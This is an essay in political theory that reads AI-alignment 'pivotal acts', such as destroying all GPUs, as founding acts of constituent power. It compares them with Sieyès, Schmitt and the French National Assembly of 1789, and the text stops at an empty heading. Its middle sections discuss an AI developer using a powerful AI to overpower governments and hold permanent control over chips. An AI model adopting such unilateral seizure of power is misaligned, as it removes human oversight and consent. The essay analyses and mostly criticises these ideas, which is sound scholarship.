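# Pivotal acts as constituent power and law-founding violence

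## What a pivotal act is, and what it means to found a political order

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, a pivotal act is a decisive action that greatly raises the chance of a good long-term future. The usual example is one AI developer using a powerful AI to stop everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. That developer would hold, at least for a while, a veto over what every government and company on Earth may build, and no existing law provides for such a veto. Political theorists have argued since the eighteenth century about acts that create a political order without permission from the previous one. Very little published work connects the two literatures, so most claims about pivotal acts as political foundings are inference.

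### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long horizon excludes things that are merely good. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis do not qualify, because neither would change the danger from AI.

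The article illustrates this with a deck of cards in which a few aces represent superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability. Cards are dealt until a red ace (good) or a black ace (bad) turns up. A card that slows the dealing by 1 percent makes no significant difference. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal. A card that changes the aces left in the deck from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal.

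Arbital calls this a guarded definition, meaning that people should resist stretching it. The worry is that people seeking research funding often defend a project as "relevant" even after others show that it would do little about the main danger. An AI so tightly confined that it can only confirm whether certain theorems have proofs would not be pivotal. It would help mathematics, and mathematics helps alignment research, but so do many other things, and this AI's share of the result would be small. An AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed would be pivotal by Arbital's standard. The copies would still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail, but the AI counts because they could do a century of unhurried work in under four days while everyone else was still racing.

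Until late 2021, the word "pivotal" also covered disasters, so an AI killing everyone counted as a pivotal event. This caused confusion, because the difficulty of the easiest pivotal act depended heavily on whether destroying the world counted. Researchers had already begun to use the term only for winning moves. The article now does the same and calls the bad events "existential catastrophes".

Usage has loosened since then. MIRI released a series of conversations about AI risk in 2021, and the term spread with them. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most people picked it up from context and never read the definition. Many now use it for shutting down all rival AI projects, or for removing the time pressure they create. The post objects to an even looser use that includes anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. One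 reply reasonably points out that a delay of, say, six years can qualify if somebody has a plan that needs only those six years to succeed.

Other people want to drop the idea altogether. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees that humanity may need to leave a dangerous path, but would rather see many people and institutions bring this about through many separate acts. He accepts that this requires more coordination and expects it to involve less extreme risk-taking. A critic in the LessWrong discussion compares the problem to a nuclear power plant. Firefighters may occasionally save one by heroism, but most of a plant's safety comes from layers of modest precautions. A defender of the term replies that AI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from here to a good future without some major deliberate action. The defender is right that a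 general rule about complex systems settles little about a technology with no precedent. But the critic claims only that most safety comes from sources other than heroism, and the reply does not really address that. The disagreement matters politically because many small acts can mostly run through existing parliaments, regulators and treaties, whereas a single act large enough to remake everyone's prospects probably cannot.

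A political theorist may find it odd that the definition contains so little politics. It sorts acts by their effect on the odds, with no condition on who acts, who gave permission, or what happens to the actor's power afterward. Arbital's examples do hint at politics. Among possible pivotal acts, it lists an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, and adds that "in the nice case" the prevention would be only temporary. It lists a unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies as a borderline case, along with a gene therapy that raises everyone's IQ to at least 120. The definition therefore allows an act to be pivotal without founding anything, and leaves open whether founding a world state would be pivotal.

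### The acute risk period

A pivotal act would end the *acute risk period*. On LessWrong, this term refers to the time in which all of civilisation could be destroyed, whether by nuclear war or by AI. Writers on pivotal acts usually use it more narrowly, for the time in which some actor could build an AI that kills everyone or permanently takes control.

MIRI (2017) set out the reasoning in a fundraising appeal, working backwards from the future it wanted. It argued that nobody yet knows what the best long-run future looks like, so humanity needs a stable period in which to find out. People who make irreversible choices in a hurry will choose catastrophically badly, so the acute risk has to end first. MIRI expected that this would take an AI with only the abilities the job required, in the hands of a project with a technological lead, "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good.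 It did not believe any such project existed. These criteria are all virtues of the people in charge and include no mandate from anyone else, and the plan leaves open who would govern during the stable period.

The question has become pressing in late 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of a world in which a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, and his company delayed training its next model from November to January. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least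 six weeks* that the company wants its competitors to do the same but cannot make them.

### The problem of founding

A parking fine is valid because a local bylaw allows it. A statute allows the council to make bylaws, and the constitution gives parliament the power to pass statutes. The chain ends there, because no law within a legal order can authorise the creation of that order when none of its laws existed yet. If an earlier constitution permitted the new one, the same problem applies to the earlier constitution.

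Lawyers call the two sides of this gap constituted power and constituent power. Constituted power is any office or power created by a constitution, such as a parliament, a court or a president. Constituent power is the power to make the constitution itself, and whoever holds it needs no authority from an earlier legal order. The Abbé Sieyès, a theorist of the French Revolution, gave the distinction its classic form. He argued that government is a delegated office, that no delegate can change the terms of its own delegation, and that the nation, which does the delegating, stands above the constitution. Rousseau had already identified a basic difficulty with this idea, which was that the effect would have to become the cause. A crowd of strangers would have to agree on a constitution for their common good, but only life under such a constitution would make them a people capable of agreeing.

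The legal theorist Loughlin, in *The Concept of Constituent Power*, sorts modern responses into schools of thought. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that a legal rule gets its validity only from a higher rule. The highest is a basic norm that nobody enacted and that lawyers must presuppose. Kelsen thought that who had the right to make the first constitution was a political question that legal science cannot answer. Loughlin thinks this tidy account is useless for this purpose because it leaves out the political conditions that sustain a constitution.

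Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the same period, based a constitution's validity on a decision rather than on a presupposition, as Kelsen had. For Schmitt, a constitution is valid because a political will made it and still supports it. That will is hard to see in quiet times, but it shows in a state of exception, when ordinary law is set aside so that someone can meet an emergency. Nobody can list the emergencies beforehand, so no rule can settle in advance who should do what. Schmitt therefore defined the sovereign, the holder of final authority in a state, as the one "who decides on the exception", meaning the one who judges that the emergency has come and acts to end it.

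A developer who announced that rival AI projects were about to kill everyone, and then stopped them by force, would be doing both of those things. But Schmitt's theory fits this case imperfectly, because his sovereign protects the unity of a people that already exists as a state. Humanity has no state, so a developer who acted on the whole world would have no such people to act for and no such unity to defend.

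Loughlin takes a position between the two. He agrees with Schmitt that foundings are political and often violent, but denies that they ever begin from nothing. Someone has to take the initiative and say who "we" are, but that claim becomes true only if people come to recognise themselves in it and build institutions around it. He calls it a fallacy to equate constituent power with material strength, even the strength of a crowd. He also warns that a sovereign who claims to embody a united people will treat all opposition as the enemy, and people who carry out a pivotal act to save humanity might easily see their opponents that way.

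Loughlin's account seems to best describe how constitutions have gained authority. If it also holds for pivotal acts, no AI could give its owner constituent power by strength alone. The account's weakness is that recognition takes years, while a pivotal act would put enormous power in someone's hands on the first day.

During that interval the actor might have neither legality nor legitimacy. Legality is conformity with existing law, which a court can usually check. Legitimacy is having the right to rule, and a government can be legal without it, as when officials follow every procedure of a fraudulent constitution. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that a ruler has this right, which is easier to observe. He traced that belief to devotion to an exceptional leader, respect for custom, and acceptance of the rules by which rulers get their power. A developer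 that had just carried out a pivotal act could rely on at most the first of these. Even if everyone came to believe that the developer had the right to rule, they could be mistaken.

The German word *Gewalt* means violence or brute force, as in *Gewalttat* (an act of violence), but also public authority, as in *Staatsgewalt* (the authority of the state) and *Gewaltenteilung* (the separation of powers). Constituent power itself is *verfassunggebende Gewalt*. English translators have to choose "violence", "force", "power" or "authority" each time, and any choice obscures a suspicion that the German word keeps visible, that authority may be force that has lasted. Walter Benjamin built an essay on this ambiguity, separating the violence that founds law from the violence that preserves it.

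### Justified, lawful, and owed obedience

People arguing about pivotal acts tend to conflate three questions: whether the act is morally justified, whether it is lawful, and whether it gives the actor a right to be obeyed.

Suppose a passenger on a ferry sees a rock that the captain has missed. She has no time to explain, so she shoves him aside, takes the wheel and steers clear. Nearly everyone would say she did right. She may well have broken the law, which puts the captain in command, although a court might accept a plea of necessity. While the rock is close, the others on board ought to let her steer, but they owe this to one another, for their safety, more than to her, and the duty ends once the ferry has passed the rock.

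Then she keeps the wheel. She says there are more rocks ahead and that she is the only person aboard who has shown she can spot them. Both claims may be true, but they give her no right to choose the port, ration the food or lock the captain in his cabin. The captain was in the opposite position when he steered at the rock, because he had legal authority and a recognised claim to obedience, but his action was indefensible.

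Her command might become rightful later. The passengers could vote for her, though a vote would count for little while she has the wheel and nobody else can reach it. The owners could radio their approval. Or people could get used to her and do as she says, which would make her command effective but not rightful.

The second half of the story is the harder one for pivotal acts, because one swerve does not remove a danger that other people can recreate. Even a developer who destroyed the world's AI chips would have to stop anyone from making more until AI could be made safe. "There are more rocks" would be true for years, perhaps decades, and the strongest argument for the rescue would also be an argument for never handing back the wheel.

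The first question about any such act, historical or proposed, is whether it suspends a political order or founds one. Schmitt made this distinction between a dictatorship that sets the constitution aside in order to restore it and one that removes it to make another. The actor's stated intention is weak evidence of which kind an act is. Better evidence is whether anyone else can declare the emergency over, and whether the old institutions still exist to take their powers back.

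The next question is in whose name the actor acts. Revolutionaries have usually said "the nation" or "the people". A developer would have to say "humanity". Humanity as a whole has never met, voted or appointed anyone, and the act would be directed against some of its members.

The last question is what could legitimate the act afterwards. Candidates include success, habitual obedience, a court's recognition, a free vote, and a real surrender of the power once the danger has passed.

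## Destroying the world's AI chips: the standard example

The most discussed pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units), the chips on which companies train and run large AI models. Yudkowsky made the example famous in 2022, in a long list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He offered it as an illustration and said he did not advocate it. People keep arguing about it because it is concrete enough to show how much power a pivotal act would need, and that power looks a lot like a government's.

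### Why a safe AI would not be enough

The argument begins with a time limit. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups become able to do what only the leader could do before. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. He thought that if the large developers all agreed to hold back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

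Yudkowsky argues that building only an AI too weak to hurt anyone is not enough. A sponge is also safe, but having one does not prevent a careless laboratory (he named Facebook's) from destroying the world six months later. The leading project therefore has to use its AI, while it still has few rivals or none, for a single very large task that stops everyone else from doing so.

Yudkowsky chose burning all GPUs as an example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires. He called it a "mild overestimate", for a reason that is a little odd but valid. If destroying the chips were the easiest act that worked, he would have to recommend it. Since something easier would do, he can use the example to indicate the power required and truthfully deny that he advocates it. He wants anyone proposing a way to make AI safe to ask whether it would work on an AI that could shut down every GPU in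 the world. He thinks many clever proposals immediately fail this test, because either the AI could not do anything so powerful or the proposal could not keep such an AI safe.

In 2022 he did not name the easier act he had in mind. He wrote that all known pivotal acts lie outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can respectably discuss in public, and that he expected them to stay there. His reticence may be prudent, but people cannot consent to a plan that nobody has told them about, so any approval would have to come afterwards.

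Yudkowsky also claimed that there are "no pivotal weak acts". Such an act would be something that people cannot already do without AI, that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do, and that would keep every other AI from destroying the world a year later. He wrote that people had looked for one and found nothing, and that there was no reason to expect one to exist. The developer's opponents do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the developer. Beating them takes an AI that can work out what its owners could not, and such an AI is no longer too weak to be dangerous. He mocked the idea of having a language model make scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which he thought would be "cool" but would stop nobody.

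The reasoning depends on the opponents staying opposed, because a task that takes enormous power when everyone fights it takes much less when they help. In the comments on Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), a post against planning such acts, one reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an obedient superintelligence in a basement would need no political skill, and a politician who could get the whole world to obey would need no technology. Any realistic plan needs some of each. Yudkowsky's claim concerns plans that involve hardly any politics. It doesn't rule out a worldwide agreement to stop building AI, which governments could make without an AI's help.

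### A fire, a device or an authority

"Burn all GPUs" could describe a single act of destruction, a device that keeps destroying new chips, or a standing authority that inspects factories and punishes offenders. The three differ in who makes the rule, who applies it, who may change it and who hears appeals.

Destroying the chips once does not establish a rule. Their owners have broken no law, and making a GPU is as legal as it was before. Parliaments still sit, the police can arrest the developer's staff, and the owners can sue them in the ordinary courts, where the staff could plead necessity. The act is a very large crime, possibly a justified one, but it neither founds a legal order nor suspends one.

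Destroying the chips would also fail, as a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. Every government on Earth would treat the team as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. Countries would then rebuild the factories and carry on developing AI, in a more hostile world with a stronger urge to race. To prevent this, the team's AI would have to be able to defeat every country's armed forces. To keep society from collapsing, the team would probably have to replace the existing governments, take them over or win them over. The reader doubted that an AI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than a fully benevolent superintelligence, and didn't think that convincing governments in the first place was obviously harder.

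One commenter immediately conceded that melting the GPUs would not be a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from making new ones, but denied that the team would need an army. Propaganda might persuade governments to cooperate, or a device that was very hard to get rid of might destroy GPUs and do little else. The commenter meant these as illustrations, not serious plans. The reader answered that propaganda on that scale amounted to becoming the world government, and that people would find ways around the device's definition of a GPU. The reader added that if the general idea was workable, somebody should be able to name a workable version. MIRI might have a secret one, but an outsider had to allow for the possibility that it was deluding itself. Another participant more or less agreed, and said that such problems were why Yudkowsky thought humanity was doomed. Governments would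 not coordinate, and any act strong enough to work without them was almost impossible to carry out safely.

A device that keeps destroying new chips enforces a rule that nobody may have them. The developer makes the rule once, by building the device, and the device applies it to everyone. Yudkowsky described something like this as suspending AI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". The main political question is who holds the unlock, because whoever does can change the rule. If the developer holds it, the developer is the world's legislature on AI chips and its only court of appeal, since a hospital that lost its computers to the device could get relief only by asking for an exception. That would be an almost mechanical form of Schmitt's power to decide on the exception. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, has argued that a developer in such a position should hand its power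 over. If nobody holds the unlock, nobody can repeal the rule, even after AI has become safe.

One rule would also not be enough for long. In a separate discussion, a sceptic predicted that chip designers would work out how the device identified forbidden chips and design AI chips that it would permit. The reply was that a team with this much power could make further moves. But each further move is a new rule that somebody has to decide on, so a team that built the device to avoid governing would have to legislate every time an engineer found a loophole.

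A standing authority would keep chips out of people's hands through familiar means, with a body to write the rule, inspectors to apply it, a procedure for amending it, and a tribunal to hear factory owners' complaints. This is probably the least frightening method to live under, because an official can admit a mistake. It is also the most obviously a founding, because it creates offices with power over every state. One participant in these debates imagined a similar institution, an AI "security service" modelled on national ones, that would protect the world from dangerous AI and otherwise let humanity work out what it wants. This participant suspected that anyone able to destroy the world's chips safely and permanently could build the security service instead.

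"World government" seems a fair name for this authority, because it would need the final say over every government on that one subject and the strength to defeat any of them. That is sovereignty in Schmitt's sense, even if the authority ran no schools, collected no taxes and had only a page of laws. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material without being a world government, because states created it, pay for it and supply any force behind it. A developer acting alone would have no states behind it. The reader's objection therefore seems to succeed against a lone developer, but not against inspection in general.

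When someone asked Yudkowsky whether a government would back the team, he said he did not see how anyone would get into that position in anything like the current world. He did not expect the owner or host government of any big AI laboratory to knowingly go along with a pivotal act. The best he could imagine was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, might form a closed-off team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. The questioner thought larger powers would be tempted to take the AI and the team from such a small state.

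Yudkowsky also counts an act as pivotal only if it still works after existing governments have reacted, so an attempt that ended in arrests would be a failure. The theory accounts for how governments would react but does not require their permission. A team acting in secret from both its employer and its state would start with very little authority, whereas rebel assemblies have often had elected members.

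In response to such worries, a defender of the example thought it plausible that the whole world would "roll over" for about ten years after such a display of force. Once the danger was past, people could take twenty years, or a hundred, to argue about whether the act had been proper. That debate would be quite valuable, but it could not overturn the act unless the people arguing could also open the device.

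In *We should think about the pivotal act again* (2025), Barten argues that if an AI took away people's GPUs without explaining why, they would rise up, and the AI would have to suppress them forever. Controlling chips would then be only one of its many methods. He calls the core of the traditional pivotal act "social, not technical". He instead wants a friendly superintelligence to demonstrate its abilities harmlessly, warn the public about the danger from AI, and switch itself off, leaving people to choose regulation for themselves.

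This would keep lawmaking where it is now, which is an advantage over the device. But the choice may be less voluntary than Barten hopes. The public would be under heavy pressure, having just watched a superintelligence show what it can do and heard it warn that the next one may kill everybody. If the warning is true, though, most of that pressure comes from the facts, and voters face the same kind of pressure whenever their country is at war.

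### Can a device be law?

Suppose the device works, its makers have died, nobody can unlock it, and people all over the world leave GPUs alone. This might look like a new law for the whole world.

Yudkowsky's later *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) distinguishes lawful force from banditry. In a well-run state, force comes from a short list of known sources, and people can predict when the state will use it and avoid it by following the rules. Yudkowsky adds that force against superintelligence would also have to be universal and uniform. The device does very well by these criteria, better than most police forces. If its makers announced the rule, anyone could stay out of trouble by not making GPUs, and the device would treat everyone alike and could not be bribed. It clearly fails only the requirement that a state back it.

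A commenter on the essay accepted the case for predictable punishment but denied that it must come from a state. In the English Civil War, the commenter argued, Parliament's force against Charles I drew its legitimacy from loyalty to norms the king was violating, not from Parliament's place in the state. States can also be capricious. If this is correct, the lack of a state does not disqualify the device. But Parliament could appeal to English norms older than the quarrel, whereas no accepted norm forbids making computer chips. The device's makers would be enforcing a rule they had just invented. Their best claim would be to some broader norm, such as the one against gambling with other people's lives.

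The deeper problem is that nobody can obey the device. A no-parking sign and a concrete bollard both keep cars off the pavement, but drivers obey only the sign. They can misread it, argue about whether it covers ambulances, or ignore it and later admit that they were wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished having to do something, as when a gunman demands money, from having an obligation to do it. The device could leave everyone on Earth with no choice without placing anyone under an obligation.

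So the device is not law by itself, though law might develop around it. People might come to think it wrong to make GPUs, courts might refuse to enforce contracts for them, and governments might independently prosecute people who made them. The device would then help enforce a legal prohibition, but the law would belong to those courts and governments. Until then, the device would have only as much authority as its makers had. Residents can ask the council that put up a bollard to take it down, but if the device's makers were dead, there would be nobody to ask.

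### Critch's case against planning it

Critch is mostly concerned with what happens long before anyone could destroy any chips. He considers an institution that intends, once it has a powerful AI, to shut down all other such projects by force. He counts any method as force if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The institution would have to hire people who can live with a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and outsiders would find it hard to work with. Recruits who sounded too conventional would arouse suspicion, and staff turnover would weaken the sense of an "us" against the world. Once the institution had its AI, the staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, and this would put them in a bad frame of mind for the most dangerous decision of their lives.

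Competitors also respond to the intention itself. A company that expects the winner to shut down the losers has a stronger reason to win and to take risks on the way. If it expects a rival to attack its hardware, its staff will also fear for their own safety. Critch concludes that the plan increases the danger even if nobody ever carries it out. He had met at least a dozen people who were serious about it, though he was glad that the successful laboratories did not seem to support it. One commenter doubted that the plan would make companies race harder, since they already have ample reason to. This objection is weaker against the point about fear, because ordinary commercial rivalry gives a company no reason to expect a raid.

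Critch agrees with the advocates that AI could cause human extinction, and that if one group builds a safe AI while other projects keep running, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AI eventually. But he would say that "the world", rather than "the group", allows the other projects to run, which makes stopping them everyone's responsibility. He also denies that the leading group must stop them itself. Well before it built a safe AI, the group would have surprising abilities to show influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

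Critch thinks humanity should have the means to disable hardware in an emergency, for example when an AI has escaped onto the internet or a country is developing one recklessly, but he does not want AI developers to plan and build those means. "It matters who does things", as he puts it. This is close to a constitutional argument, although he does not present it as one. A developer with that power would compete in the race, judge which of its competitors were dangerous, and disable their hardware. Most legal systems forbid people to judge their own cause, however good their judgement may be. A commenter who summarised Critch's view compared getting "a legitimate authority" to impose an off-switch with trying to "manufacture your own authority" to do it. The second phrase is a fair description of constituent power, although nobody in the discussion used that term.

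John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Critch had listed the drawbacks of aiming at a unilateral act without comparing it with aiming at a joint act by governments. He cared about which would reduce the chance of extinction more, and he thought aiming at a unilateral act would make success several orders of magnitude more likely, enough to outweigh every problem on Critch's list. As evidence about governments, he cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The world has still not banned it, even though governments have had plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations, people know what plagues look like, and no giant industry profits from making them. He therefore expected AI to be harder to stop. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act in isolation, without the years of hostile intention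 that would have to come first.

Critch listed drawbacks but did not compare them with anything. Wentworth did make a comparison, but he gave no calculation to support its orders of magnitude, and it measured only survival. By that measure, an act that saved everyone but left the people who carried it out in charge permanently would be a complete success, even though this is the outcome that people who worry about authority most want to avoid. Wentworth later made a partial concession about governments. He thought they had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research over the following year, though he did not expect a ban.

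Another commenter wrote that people consider a unilateral act because most organisations do not share their fear. Telling them that this is the United Nations' job does not help if they cannot persuade the United Nations to care, the commenter argued, because "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Yudkowsky called Critch's emergency capability obviously impossible in real life and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first. Critch granted that he might take Yudkowsky's side of a bet on this, but thought it unproductive to give up on mainstream institutions. He later developed that view in his post on pivotal processes.

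Another commenter suggested a middle position, in which nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but a good person who happened to end up with an AI capable of one should perhaps use it. Good people would then have no reason to race one another, since each would be equally happy for any of the others to act. The commenter admitted that "good" and "bad" were very simple terms. Rivals also rarely agree on who is good, and a norm that allows good people to seize power will look like permission to anyone who thinks they are good enough.

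### The word "legitimate"

Critch had originally written of supporting "legitimate global regulatory efforts". One commenter objected that "legitimate" called to mind an international managerial class that uses it as a status word, to attack whatever it dislikes. If somebody had invented a new COVID test in 2020, a critic might have said that it did not work, that it had bad side effects, that the FDA had not approved it, or that the inventor's boss would not allow it. Calling the test "not legitimate" blurs these distinct claims together, as if each implied the rest.

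Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback on the post and changed the text to refer to regulatory efforts "from a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording is better because people can find out who has consented, whereas a dispute over status can go on indefinitely. But it doesn't specify whose consent counts or how broad the base must be. A treaty among twenty governments has a broader base than a company's decision, yet most of the people it affects have not agreed to anything.

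The complaint is a good objection to careless use of the word. But the word is still useful, because a pivotal act could be beneficial and lawful without giving the people who carry it out a right to be obeyed.

### Where the proposal's authors stand now

The people at MIRI who made the example famous now campaign for an international halt. MIRI began to turn towards policy and public communication in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by its technical governance team. The team wants the world to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. It expects the world to use the switch eventually, and to resume the work only when researchers have good grounds for thinking it safe, perhaps decades later.

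The agenda also contains something like the comparison that Wentworth found missing. It rates each strategy for the risk of losing control of AI, of misuse, of war, and of locking in a bad regime such as a permanent global dictatorship. It rates the international halt low on every risk except lock-in, which it rates medium. A project in which the US government raced ahead and took unilateral control of AI development worldwide is rated high on every risk except misuse. These ratings are the team's judgements, not measurements, and the second is for a project run by a state. A private company would start with less of a mandate than the US government has, and it is hard to see why other countries would submit to it more peacefully.

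Yudkowsky made his own statement in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that unlawful violence cannot prevent the disaster, because others would replace any executive or company that dropped out, and that only force with "the shape of law" can work. He wants a treaty that would keep the specialised chips intact but gather them into a limited number of data centres under international supervision and inspection.

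It is uncertain how far this is a change of principle. He argues against violence mostly on the grounds that it would not work, and that argument does not apply to a developer who could stop every rival at once. The more important change may be that he and his colleagues now see no prospect of making such a powerful AI safe in time. Still, he now writes that only lawful, state-backed force can solve the problem, which is a stronger claim than his pessimism about the technology required.

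MIRI has kept to this course. MIRI (2025) described its governance work as mainly finding ways to halt superintelligence development and discussing them with policymakers. MIRI's June 2026 update, *Announcing* (2026), lists an opinion piece urging the US government to lead the coordination of a global halt. In October MIRI updated a memo collecting signs that China is willing to engage on AI governance. According to The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that anything short of an effective treaty shutting AI down would be a "sad little consolation prize".

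A treaty handles the problem of founding much better than a device would, because governments would make the rule and could later change it. But a treaty normally binds only the states that join. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that any country that seriously understood the threat would want to sign and help with enforcement. For a country that did not, Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He says diplomats should first warn North Korea that it is terrifying the United States and China, and if it refuses to shut the data centre down, the allies should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. North Korea would then have to live under a rule it had no part in making. The justification would be that it would have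 agreed if it had understood the threat, which a lone developer could also claim about everyone on Earth.

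## The French National Assembly of 1789 and the coup of 1799

In July 1788, with the French government close to bankruptcy, Louis XVI announced that he would summon the Estates-General, an assembly that had last met in 1614. It opened in May 1789 with deputies from three orders: the clergy, the nobility and the Third Estate, which meant everybody else. By custom each order had one vote, so the clergy and nobility, with about 200,000 members, could outvote the Third Estate's roughly 25 million by two to one.

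The Third Estate's deputies refused to work on those terms. On 10 June they began checking the credentials of all the deputies and invited the other two orders to join them, but only a few of the lower clergy came. On 17 June they voted by 490 to 90 to call themselves the National Assembly. From then on they issued decrees instead of resolutions and claimed the right to remake the constitution without the king's permission. No French law gave them this right, since the king had summoned them as one of three orders.

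Their argument came from *What Is the Third Estate?*, a pamphlet that had circulated since January. Its author, Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, was a churchman who hated aristocratic privilege and represented the Third Estate of Paris in the assembly. Lembcke and Weber reprint the pamphlet in *Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès* (2014), a selection of his political writings.

### A nation before its constitution

Sieyès asks his readers to imagine a society forming in three stages. At first, isolated individuals wish to unite, and he holds that this wish already makes them a nation. They then discuss their common needs and form a common will. Eventually they become too numerous and scattered to decide everything together, so they entrust part of their power to a few of them. Government appears only at this last stage, and it holds its power on the nation's behalf.

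A constitution is therefore a set of instructions for the people in charge, and Sieyès finds absurd the idea that it also binds the nation that issued it. Nobody existed before the nation to impose rules on it. The nation cannot have bound itself either, because the only party to a contract with oneself can cancel it at any time. He adds that trying to bind the nation would be dangerous, because a tyrant who briefly held power could write procedures so restrictive that the nation could never get rid of him by following them.

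He then turns to the quarrel of 1789. The orders disagreed about how to vote, and they could not settle this by voting, because the result would depend on which method they used. When the parts of a constitution are in dispute, none of them can be the judge, so only the nation can decide. Since 26 million people cannot meet in one place, they must elect *extraordinary representatives* for the single task of settling the constitution. These representatives stand in for the nation while they do it, so the old rules don't apply to them.

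The point about deadlock is hard to rebut, and it would apply to any constitution whose main institutions had stopped recognising one another. The first stage is more doubtful, because Sieyès's argument requires the nation to exist as soon as people wish to unite, and he does not say how they know with whom they are uniting.

### What a claimant would need

The theory gives revolutionaries less freedom than it seems to, because anyone who claims constituent power needs a nation that someone could consult. Sieyès located France's in its 40,000 parishes. He wanted groups of twenty to thirty parishes to elect deputies, the groups to form provinces, and the provinces to send representatives to Paris with special powers over the constitution. When some people objected that this would take too long, he replied that the plan could have done more for the nation in four months than the progress of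 public opinion could do in half a century.

His calculation was crude, but it at least counted the opponents who would lose. Each deputy of the Third Estate represented about 50,000 people, so 200,000 nobles and priests were equivalent to about four votes. He reasoned that if the deputies required half their own votes plus five to pass a decision, a majority of the nation would be behind it even if every noble and priest in France opposed it.

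Sieyès wanted to limit representatives who had this much freedom by appointing them for one purpose and a limited time. He would also have barred them from the ordinary parliament they were designing, because he feared they would favour a body they were about to join.

The deputies of June 1789 met these conditions only in part. They had real electors, many of whom had asked for a constitution in their written instructions. But they had been elected to the Estates-General, not to a special assembly with the sole task of writing a constitution. The pamphlet had described a more patient course, in which the Third Estate would put off all final decisions and ask the nation to elect such an assembly. Sieyès called this the most straightforward and magnanimous option. The deputies took the other option, which he had admitted might seem a little abrupt.

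The deputies also loosened their electors' control over them. *Constituent power and its institutions* (Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues, 2021) recounts that deputies such as Pétion thought only direct or semi-direct democracy was consistent with the people's power, and their camp wanted voters to give representatives binding instructions. Mirabeau's camp wanted representatives to use their own judgement, and the Assembly sided with Mirabeau. The deputies had taken on the work of a special assembly without a special election, and then freed themselves from the details of the mandate they had. This is a real weakness in their claim, though they still had far more of a mandate than the king or the nobles did.

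Sieyès was much less strict about who could call the nation together. When the country is in danger, he wrote, people should ask who does not have that right. He thought the king especially well placed to do it, because the king could notify everyone, name a meeting place and remove obstruction by corporate interests. But the king had authority only to bring about a decision on the constitution, not to make it.

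### The unlimited will

Later readers often took Sieyès to mean that the people's will has no limits. In *Constituent Power*, Kalyvas traces the idea that a people may make its own constitution, unbound by earlier norms, through the independence movements of South America, the Caribbean and the Balkans. Schmitt drew on Sieyès for his theory of the Weimar constitution, and Hannah Arendt blamed the French revolutionaries for making the nation's will the source of both power and law. Readers who see Sieyès this way can quote many passages from his pamphlet, including the claim that the nation's will is always the supreme law.

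Scholars still disagree about how Sieyès understood constituent power. *The Long Shadow of Constituent Power* attributes to both Sieyès and Schmitt the view that legal devices cannot constrain the people's power to make a constitution. Lembcke and Weber think that Schmitt misread Sieyès. On their reading, Sieyès places the nation in a state of nature, but not the body that drafts the constitution, which has a task and a mandate. *The Constrained Convention* develops this reading to argue that every constituent assembly must respect its mandate from the people and the requirements of the common interest, and applies these two limits to the making of a new constitution in Chile.

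By 1795 Sieyès wanted to limit the people's power as well. In a speech to the Convention, the assembly that then governed France, he called unlimited powers "a political monster". He argued that people who form a society pool only as much power as it takes to enforce each person's rights and duties. A state that took everything would be a *ré-totale* instead of a republic. He proposed a constitutional jury to judge alleged violations of the constitution, but the Convention unanimously rejected it.

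He had lived through the Terror by then and feared for his life, so the speech may not show what he thought in 1789. But the pamphlet already puts natural law above the nation and limits the nation's representatives to a task. Both texts also make the point that matters most for a pivotal act, that people who act in the nation's name may do only what it sent them to do. In 1795 he called those who go further "usurpers".

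### Who decides who the people are?

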